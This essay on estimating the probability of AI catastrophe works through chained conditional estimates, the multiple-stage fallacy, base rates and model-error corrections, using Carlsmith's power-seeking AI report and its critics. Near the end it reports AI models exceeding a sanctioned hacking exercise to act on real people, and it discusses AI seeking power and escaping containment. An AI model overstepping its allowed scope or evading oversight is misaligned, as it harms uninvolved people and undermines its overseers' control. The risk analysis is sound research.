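A forecast of human extinction can never be scored as correct, because nobody would be left to score it. Forecasting tournaments can collect experts' probabilities of extinction and show how far they disagree, but the forecasts can't be scored before their deadline, and anyone scoring them afterwards will find that extinction didn't happen. Anyone who counts past warnings of the end of the world will likewise find that all of them were wrong, whether the risk was negligible or we were very lucky.

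## How should the steps of a scenario be multiplied?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so people who want a probability for it usually split the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Under the chain rule, each estimate should assume that the earlier steps have happened, but people who apply the rule can still get very different answers. Two researchers who applied it to the same three steps towards an AI catastrophe got about 5 per cent and 77 per cent.

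### Carlsmith's six steps

The lower figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can outdo the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The table gives the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

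| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability that every step so far happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
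| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure of steps 3 and 5. On step 3, he expected that building a system whose aims completely match people's would be very hard. But a system is safe enough for his purposes if it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many failures beforehand. On step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world. After early failures, governments might pass laws or ban some systems, much as the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But a world that had already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble.

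He warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he put in the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall probability was now above 10 per cent. The note doesn't give new figures for the steps, but raising step 5 from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough to bring the total to 10.3 per cent. AI progress since 2021 makes his 65 per cent for step 1 look low, but raising that to 100 per cent would, on its own, only bring the total to 7.9 per cent.

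### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016), Yudkowsky advised people never to estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. His main example was a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about a 2 per cent chance of passing all six. By March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 per cent.

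Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August, since Trump surprised a lot of people. He objected to the estimates for the last two stages. Anyone who imagined Trump getting through the first four should also have imagined learning that they had been wrong about Republican voters, and should have raised their estimate of his chances in the last two.

Correcting this would have raised Silver's estimate only to 4.6 per cent, if we keep his 50 per cent for each of the first four stages and use the market's 74 per cent for the last two together. That is more than twice his figure but still very low. The people betting in March also knew how Trump had won, including which rivals had done badly, which nobody could have known in August. So the example is good evidence that people underestimate the probability of later steps in a chain, but weak evidence against multiplying.

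The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that the chain rule is a theorem, so it holds for any number of steps. A critic of an estimate made by multiplying steps therefore has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, or that their product is the probability of something other than the headline claim. Yudkowsky's post doesn't separate several mistakes of these kinds, though an estimate can contain one without the others.

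One mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but knowing about them may not prevent the mistake, because imagining a surprise tends to change our minds much less than living through it.

People also treat optional steps as required. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later article on the idea, points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid one. The strong incentives in Carlsmith's step 2 are partly optional too, because somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. His figures suggest that this matters little. In an appendix, he shortened the argument to three steps and left out the incentives. He then gave a 35 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to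 build than dangerous but attractive ones, once either was possible. Steps 2 and 3 of the longer version together come to 32 per cent, so the cases without strong incentives add only three percentage points.

A product can also be correct for one route but too low for an outcome that several routes could lead to. Carlsmith called his 5 per cent a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a point or two for other ways that AI might seize power. He didn't think the other routes made up close to half of the risk, because his steps are so broad that nearly every story of an AI takeover includes them. A chain built from the plot of AI 2027 would leave out far more. Marcus's eight steps, for instance, estimate the probability of that story, which is a poor guide to the probability of a catastrophe by any route.

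The last mistake is to avoid probabilities near 100 per cent. Suppose a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and someone splits it into ten steps. For the product to equal 80 per cent, the steps must average almost 98 per cent. A cautious person who never gives a step more than 90 per cent will get 35 per cent at most. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid high probabilities, and that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to keep adding steps.

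Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it let him dismiss an estimate without saying which number was wrong. His egregious example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. One commenter suggested a specific problem with the estimate. Kaufman's numbers gave a person only about a 3 per cent chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular, and in that case research on reviving people would probably be going better too. Reasoning this way through 30 steps is very hard, which is a good argument for using fewer.

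Another commenter, who took part in Tetlock's forecasting study, the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates "all the time". This is one person's memory, but it counts against a general ban on such estimates. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggested that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people often make the opposite error of not multiplying when the steps really are independent. Carlsmith added that someone who squeezes an argument into one or two steps, or just guesses the final answer, can overlook how many things the conclusion requires.

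### Steps with a common cause

Mistakes about dependence can be large even when every step looks right by itself. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and we don't know which of two kinds of world we live in. In a favourable world each step has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and in an unfavourable one each has a 30 per cent chance. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, the probability of any single step is halfway between, at 62.5 per cent. Someone who treats the steps as independent will calculate

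0.625⁵ ≈ 0.10

But within each kind of world the steps are independent, so the correct calculation is

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.387 + 0.001 ≈ 0.39

The correct answer is about four times as large. The chain rule gives the same result if we update our beliefs about the world after each step.

| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, just before this step | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones |
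|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 91% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 94.4% |

By the fifth step we are almost certain that the world is favourable, because four successes in a row would be very surprising in an unfavourable one. A forecaster who assigned 62.5 per cent to every step would be badly wrong, even though the estimates would seem modest and consistent.

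The example also suggests that we should estimate the chance of a favourable world directly, since nearly all of the answer depends on which kind of world we are in. If that chance were 20 per cent instead of 50, the answer would fall from 39 to about 16 per cent. Carlsmith made a similar suggestion in his replies to a critic. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should make that a premise and estimate its probability, while allowing some chance that he would win without being one.

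The common cause is harder to identify for AI. Carlsmith's candidates included very fast progress, humanity's general incompetence at handling problems, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He pointed out that the difficulty of aligning AI has no obvious connection to how soon people build it or how well governments respond. But two unconnected facts can still be connected in someone's credences, which depend on what that person knows. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right about two of these questions after Carlsmith had doubted him on both, Carlsmith would have reason to trust him more on the third.

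Dependence can also lower the probability of a chain, because a disaster may make people more careful. Suppose that two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, but that the first frightens governments and so cuts the chance of the second to 20 per cent. The chance of both is then 10 per cent, whereas treating them as independent gives 25. Carlsmith's steps 4 and 5 might be related in this way. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect bans on research and threats to bomb large computing centres. Step 4 could instead be a sign that AI is already too powerful to stop, which would make step 5 more likely. We can't tell from the mathematics which effect is stronger.

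### Five per cent and 77 per cent

Carlsmith was answering criticism from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report's reasoning but thought its answer was much too low. He gave his own numbers for the three-step version.

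| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous ones take power and cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | 17 |

Soares suspected that the method had produced Carlsmith's answer of 5 per cent. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step about even odds, so the product of *n* steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's answer lies between them.

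This is a fair suspicion, but there is little evidence for it. If the number of steps had determined Carlsmith's answer, the short version should have given a much higher figure than the long one, but he got about 5 per cent from both. (The unrounded products are 4.6 per cent for the short version and 5.1 for the long one. Under the conjunction rule the long version should not come out higher, but the inputs are too rough for this difference to matter.) But Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions agree, and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps, so their agreement doesn't show that the number of steps had no effect.

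Soares also tried the six-step version on himself. He chose numbers quickly and got 69 per cent, and he took the drop from 77 as a sign that he too had not fully allowed for the fallacy. But a drop of eight points is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. Most of that gap comes from the last two steps in the table, where they disagree about AI and governments.

Soares believes that an AI system is unlikely to be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage and still too weak to kill everyone, which would mean few warnings of that size. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get. For example, he called COVID-19 a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even respond by ending gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes dangerous abilities. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling,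 but thought the reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were relevant too. He was also considering a higher figure for step 5, to reflect a closer connection between trillion-dollar damage and a complete loss of power.

### Many routes to disaster, or many ways to escape

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had written the wrong outcome as a chain. He developed this view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Soares put the chance that it leads to ruin within our lifetimes at over 90 per cent. He thought that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires many things to go right. For example, somebody has to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds AGI has to be well run, and there has to be a way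 to use it to stop others from destroying the world.

Other writers have stressed that there are many routes to disaster. Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes several ways an AI system might gain enough power to be dangerous, so ruling out one of them doesn't rule out the danger. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the idea to the claim that an AI system good at science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. Such a system might have an advantage in speed or mathematical ability, among other things, and several of these advantages would each be enough alone.

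If six independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

Sceptics reply that each route also requires several steps. A machine that seizes power with an engineered virus must have that goal, be able to design the virus, get someone to make it, and avoid being caught. The 10 per cent assigned to each route is therefore itself a product of several probabilities, and needs as much justification as any other such product.

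The routes may also share a step. Suppose that all six require an AI system that wants power and escapes human control, that this has a 30 per cent chance, and that each route then has an independent one-in-three chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁶), or about 27 per cent, and adding more routes that need the same step could not raise it above 30 per cent. So if we treat events with a common cause as independent, we underestimate the probability of a chain of steps and overestimate the probability of a disaster with many routes.

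The forum writer TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. When only one of several routes can happen, their probabilities add up. If ten routes each have a 3 per cent chance, the total is 30 per cent, but someone who guesses 5 per cent for each gets 50 per cent. Adding slightly overrated routes can therefore make almost anything seem likely, just as adding steps can make it seem unlikely. TFD notes that people seldom do this sum and usually just say that the case for something is disjunctive, so nobody can check the numbers.

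MIRI's argument about advantages avoids some of these problems because it concerns a single step. If any of several advantages would let AI outperform people, that step is likely, but whether the system would be hostile is a separate question. The case for an AI catastrophe is better described as a chain of steps, some of which can happen in many ways. Carlsmith thought arguments differ in how conjunctive they really are. His example of a truly conjunctive claim was that you will win the lottery and, soon after, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the case for an AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, since someone has to build the AI and then it has to go disastrously wrong.

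Carlsmith had also tried stating his argument in reverse. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of his six steps fails, and he put the chance of that at about 95 per cent. Soares was unimpressed, because this is the same calculation the other way round. By one of De Morgan's laws, saying that several things won't all happen is the same as saying that at least one of them won't. Any argument that disaster requires a series of steps can therefore be restated as a list of ways to avoid it, and an argument that safety requires a series of steps can be reversed in the same way.

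Soares suggested that a better test is to write a separate chain of conditions for survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent. The product is a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, far below Carlsmith's 95 per cent. Soares said that these were not his own numbers.

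Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive, for instance, or a mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem. This matters a great deal to the answer. If humanity survives whenever all three conditions hold, and has a 50 per cent chance when at least one fails, the total chance of survival is

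0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61

Someone who accepted both chains as complete would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the chance of avoiding it at 22.5 per cent. Those should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 27.5. At least one chain must contain a step that isn't necessary, or a number that is far too low. Writing both chains can therefore show that there is a mistake when writing only one would not, but people still have to think about AI to find it.

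Soares accepted that his own list of things that must go right could be criticized for multiplying correlated steps. If humanity proved competent enough to solve one of the problems, it would probably be better at the others too. So the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and however many problems he lists, it can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His estimate is therefore much like the example with two kinds of world. His pessimism comes mostly from one judgement, that people will handle AI about as badly as he thinks they handled the pandemic, and the length of the list adds little to it.

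### Bentham's Bulldog's five barriers

Yudkowsky's critics and colleagues were still arguing about the fallacy ten years after he named it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent. The blogger described five barriers that could each prevent the disaster, and estimated the chance that each would work if all the earlier ones had failed.

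| Barrier | Chance that it works | Chance of getting past every barrier so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods of alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since the estimates were explicitly conditional. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that labeling the estimates conditional is not enough. He accused Bentham's Bulldog of making all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

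His strongest example concerns the second and third barriers. To reach the third, we have to assume that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. But Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that point include shaping the AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that people want), which is a large part of the training we assumed had failed. Harms asked why these were separate barriers, and suggested combining them into one with a 91 per cent chance of working.

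Combining the two figures of 70 per cent into one of 91 per cent doesn't change the result, but it makes the claim easier to judge. Someone comfortable saying 70 per cent twice may hesitate to say that alignment has a 91 per cent chance of going well. And if the failure of ordinary training is a sign that the problem is hard, the third figure should be lower. Reducing it from 70 to 40 per cent would double the final answer to 5.2 per cent.

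Harms also objected to Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to an "outside view" on each step, a general sense of how uncertain such claims usually are. He showed how this can go wrong, using a chain of steps that leads to the opposite conclusion. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and somebody gives each year a 99 per cent chance of survival because that feels about right, the chance of disaster within the century is 63 per cent. But we can't tell from a general impression whether the yearly figure should be 99 per cent or 99.99, and with 99.99 the chance of disaster would be about 1 per cent.

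Harms used a chain of his own for the near-miss barrier. For it to work, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the product is about 33 per cent, well below the 60 per cent in the table. The breakdown is useful but open to the same doubts that Harms had raised. The steps are probably correlated, since a terrifying event would make people more likely to notice, cooperate and support a ban. A permanent ban may also be unnecessary if a delay gives researchers time to solve the problem. Even if we accept his 33 per cent, the final answer only rises from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent.

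The objection that the estimate leaves out other routes to disaster matters more. Harms listed several dangers outside the five barriers, including people using a well-behaved AI to do terrible things and humans gradually losing influence without any revolt. Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8 per cent, roughly three times the 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI. It is therefore a misreading to quote the 2.6 per cent as the total risk from AI.

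Harms would replace the five barriers with two questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence, and whether things will go well if they do. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply about a 97 per cent chance that misaligned AI won't take over if somebody builds superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who gives less than a 5 per cent chance of doom in that case is overconfident or uninformed. The shorter version makes this disagreement plain but leaves out the reasons for it. To argue about whether 97 per cent is too high, they would have to go back to how well training works and what governments would do after a near miss.

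## What probability does a detailed scenario deserve?

A detailed scenario needs two probabilities, one for the exact story and one for its main claim. The exact story is nearly always very unlikely, and its probability matters very little. The main claim could be likely or unlikely, and nobody can determine which from the story.

### The story and its headline claim

Suppose a reader gives a headline claim a 15 per cent chance. The story that illustrates it adds ten details, each with a 70 per cent chance if the headline claim and all the earlier details are true. The probability of the full story is

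0.15 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 per cent, so the headline claim is about 35 times as probable as the story. A critic who puts the story's chances below half a per cent is right, but the reader can agree and still expect the headline outcome with a probability of 15 per cent.

If one of the details turns out to be false, the story's probability falls to zero. The effect on the headline claim depends on how likely the detail was if the claim is true, compared with if it is false. If the detail is equally likely either way, like Vance's election win, the claim's probability doesn't change. Suppose another detail has a 70 per cent chance if the claim is true and 60 per cent if it is false. By Bayes' rule, learning that the detail is false lowers the claim's probability from 15 to about 12 per cent. Learning that it is true raises the probability to 17 per cent, and learning that three independent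 details of this kind are true raises it only to 22 per cent.

A few details matter much more than the rest because the headline claim depends on them. A takeover within a few years, as in AI 2027, depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. It doesn't depend on Chinese spies stealing a model, since an American committee could decide to race for other reasons. A reader can identify the details that matter by removing each one in turn and asking whether the headline claim could still come true by about the same date.

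### The most likely story

Kahn and Wiener built much of *The Year 2000* around "surprise-free" projections, which continue present trends without any great shock. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, they imagined a thousand possible futures and explained that the surprise-free one might have much less than a one in a hundred chance and still be more likely than any of the other 999. If it had a 0.8 per cent chance and the others shared the rest equally, it would be about eight times as likely as each of them. They added that the most surprising outcome might be for twenty or thirty years to pass without any surprises.

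AI 2027 is a modal scenario, meaning the most probable of many, at least in its date. The team's median estimates were later, but they kept 2027 partly because, as Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten, changing the story would have been annoying. So readers who took the title as the team's central estimate expected superintelligence sooner than most of the team did.

Alexander's advice to treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast case implies roughly a one in five chance that AI progresses at least that fast. This probability is more useful than the probability of the plot because it covers every future with similarly fast progress, regardless of who is president or what the leading company is called.

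### Stating the claim and choosing a base rate

The headline claim needs its own estimate. For example, suppose a reader at the start of 2026 wanted to estimate the probability that people will lose control of AI. Her inputs are invented, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

"People lose control of AI" is too vague to score. She replaces it with the narrower claim that, by the end of 2035, AI systems acting against the instructions of the people who run them will kill at least a million people in a single incident. The claim specifies a single incident because road traffic already kills more than a million people a year, in accidents that nobody would call a loss of control. It excludes killings that people order an AI to carry out, which are a different danger with different remedies. It can also come true while people are still alive to score it. If she cared mostly about extinction,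 she would also have to estimate how often a disaster of this size would go on to kill everyone.

No AI system has done anything like this, so she looks for comparable cases. One way to get a probability from a short or empty record is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in *k* of the last *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). She applies it to ten years in a row, adding each year without the event to the record.

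| Comparison cases | Record | Chance of at least one by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with any technology, if COVID-19 began naturally | 0 in 100 years | 9% |
| Accidents with any technology, if COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident | 1 in 100 years | 17% |
| Incidents caused by AI systems | 0 in 10 years | 48% |

Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and counting that one event nearly doubles the estimate. The high figure of 48 per cent comes mostly from the formula, which gives 91 per cent when there is no record, and ten years without a disaster is too little evidence to correct for that starting point.

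Because the choice of comparison cases changes the answer this much, a reader can avoid picking the set that gives a welcome result by writing down several sets before calculating anything, dropping those with too short a record, and asking how the rest differ from the case at hand. The first two rows of the table cover every technology. Our reader guesses that AI accounts for about a quarter of the danger, alongside engineered organisms, nuclear reactors and large dams, which gives her between 2 and 4 per cent. She starts from 3 per cent, but notes that another careful person might start from 1 per cent or from 10, because AI is changing much faster than dams did and a century without disaster is therefore weaker evidence about AI.

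### Other routes and blocking events

Next, she divides the claim into a few broad steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. At first she pictures only one route to a million deaths, a cyberattack that cuts off power and water, and gives the last step 10 per cent. Then she thinks of two other routes, an engineered disease and an AI system that feeds false warnings to a nuclear command, so she raises the figure to 35 per cent.

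She also lists events that could block the scenario. Companies might shut down their data centres at the first sign of trouble, other AI systems might catch the one that misbehaves, or governments might have restricted the most capable models by then. After considering these, she lowers her probability for the third step from 45 to 30 per cent and for the last step to 25 per cent.

| Step, by the end of 2035 | Probability given the earlier steps |
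|---|---|
| 1. AI systems are able to cause a disaster of this size | 70% |
| 2. At least one of them acts seriously against its operators' instructions | 40% |
| 3. It gets past the people and software meant to contain it | 30% |
| 4. It kills at least a million people before anybody stops it | 25% |
| All four | 2.1% |

The product is close to her starting figure of 3 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, though she knew the starting figure when she chose the other figures. A large gap would have been a reason to look for a missing route or a step she had counted twice, as with the chains of Carlsmith and his critics.

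### The chance that the argument is wrong

Her 2.1 per cent assumes that the four-step argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this kind of assumption can matter. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the first of these four quantities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we give the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report's argument would be by far the most likely explanation.

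One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right.

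An estimate can also be wrong because the theory or model behind it is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct.

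Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential study put the chance that an American collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the estimated risk itself. The safety argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

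Physicists sometimes quote far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be sure enough of the physics to justify such a number, though it may be right if the physics is right. Adding independent arguments is a better way to gain confidence, and Mangano did this in a study with Steven Giddings. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would probably be harmless even if they didn't, and that if they were dangerous, such black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

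Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. By the same reasoning, doubt pushes down an estimate close to 100 per cent. Suppose someone's argument gives a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, but they admit a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and they would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it were. Their overall credence should be 78 per cent.

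The method's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and there is usually very little evidence for one. Ord and colleagues called this the hardest quantity to estimate. They also applied the method to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that reports deserve to be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise about a hundredfold.

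For AI, the correction matters most for very small numbers such as Marcus's 4 in 100 billion. His figure depends on eight steps being independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the steps have a common cause, and a 1 per cent chance that the story would come true in that case, its total probability is about 1 in 10,000. This is about 2.5 million times his figure, but still low enough to justify his view that events will not go exactly as the story describes.

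For our reader it changes little. Her argument is guesswork, not physics, so she gives it a 30 per cent chance of being flawed. If it is, she falls back on her starting figure of 3 per cent:

0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 3% ≈ 2.4%

With a fallback of 10 per cent, the answer would have been about 4.5 per cent. The choice of base rate therefore matters more than the correction for a moderate probability like hers.

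### Early signs

People can partly test a scenario about 2035 before then if they say in advance what would count as a sign that it is coming true. OpenAI has done this for hacking. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A reader who would worry more if a model passed some test should also worry less if it fails.

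In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published strong evidence that AI models can break into well-defended computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for a lot longer. In April, the first model to complete an easier test, on a small and weakly defended network, had succeeded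 in 3 of 10 attempts.

This is evidence about only part of step 1, because breaking into a company is much easier than killing a million people. It isn't evidence about step 2, because the researchers had told the models to attack. It is also weak evidence about step 3. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

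The trend may be more informative than any one test. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the older estimate implies an eightfold increase and the newer one about a 34-fold increase.

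Evidence about step 2 has to come from what models do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In September 2026 AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both findings are worrying, but going too far in a hacking exercise is very different from working against people in general. The rate of 9 in 43 also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had set the model a hacking task with its safeguards off.

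Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers more of the chain. Three of its eight main claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment which shows up everywhere but has gone unnoticed is very unlikely, and that people would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from such misalignment. These correspond roughly to steps 1, 2 and 3, and the company is less sure of the last. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

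In METR's outside review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. The review is therefore reassuring about step 1 for Anthropic's models as of July 2026, but much less so about steps 2 and 3, and it has no bearing on step 4. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

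The reassurance in October therefore rested mainly on the models' limited ability, and two findings are reasons not to rely on it for long. In December, AISI showed that two models from another company had abilities its researchers had not expected so soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

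Our reader thinks AISI's results had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if AI will be capable of such a disaster by 2035, and a 25 per cent chance if it won't, so she raises step 1 from 70 to about 85 per cent. She also raises step 2 from 40 to 55 per cent because of the unsanctioned actions, and leaves the other steps unchanged.

| Step | Start of 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability | 70% | 85% |
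| 2. Acting against instructions | 40% | 55% |
| 3. Getting past containment | 30% | 30% |
| 4. A million deaths | 25% | 25% |
| All four | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| After allowing for a flawed argument | 2.4% | 3.4% |

If she had been certain of step 1 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent. Even dramatic evidence of ability isn't enough on its own to make the whole scenario likely. But she may be wrong to leave step 3 unchanged, since a system that can break into a well-defended network is probably also harder to contain. Tests with active defenders would help to show whether it is.

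### What forecasters and specialists have said

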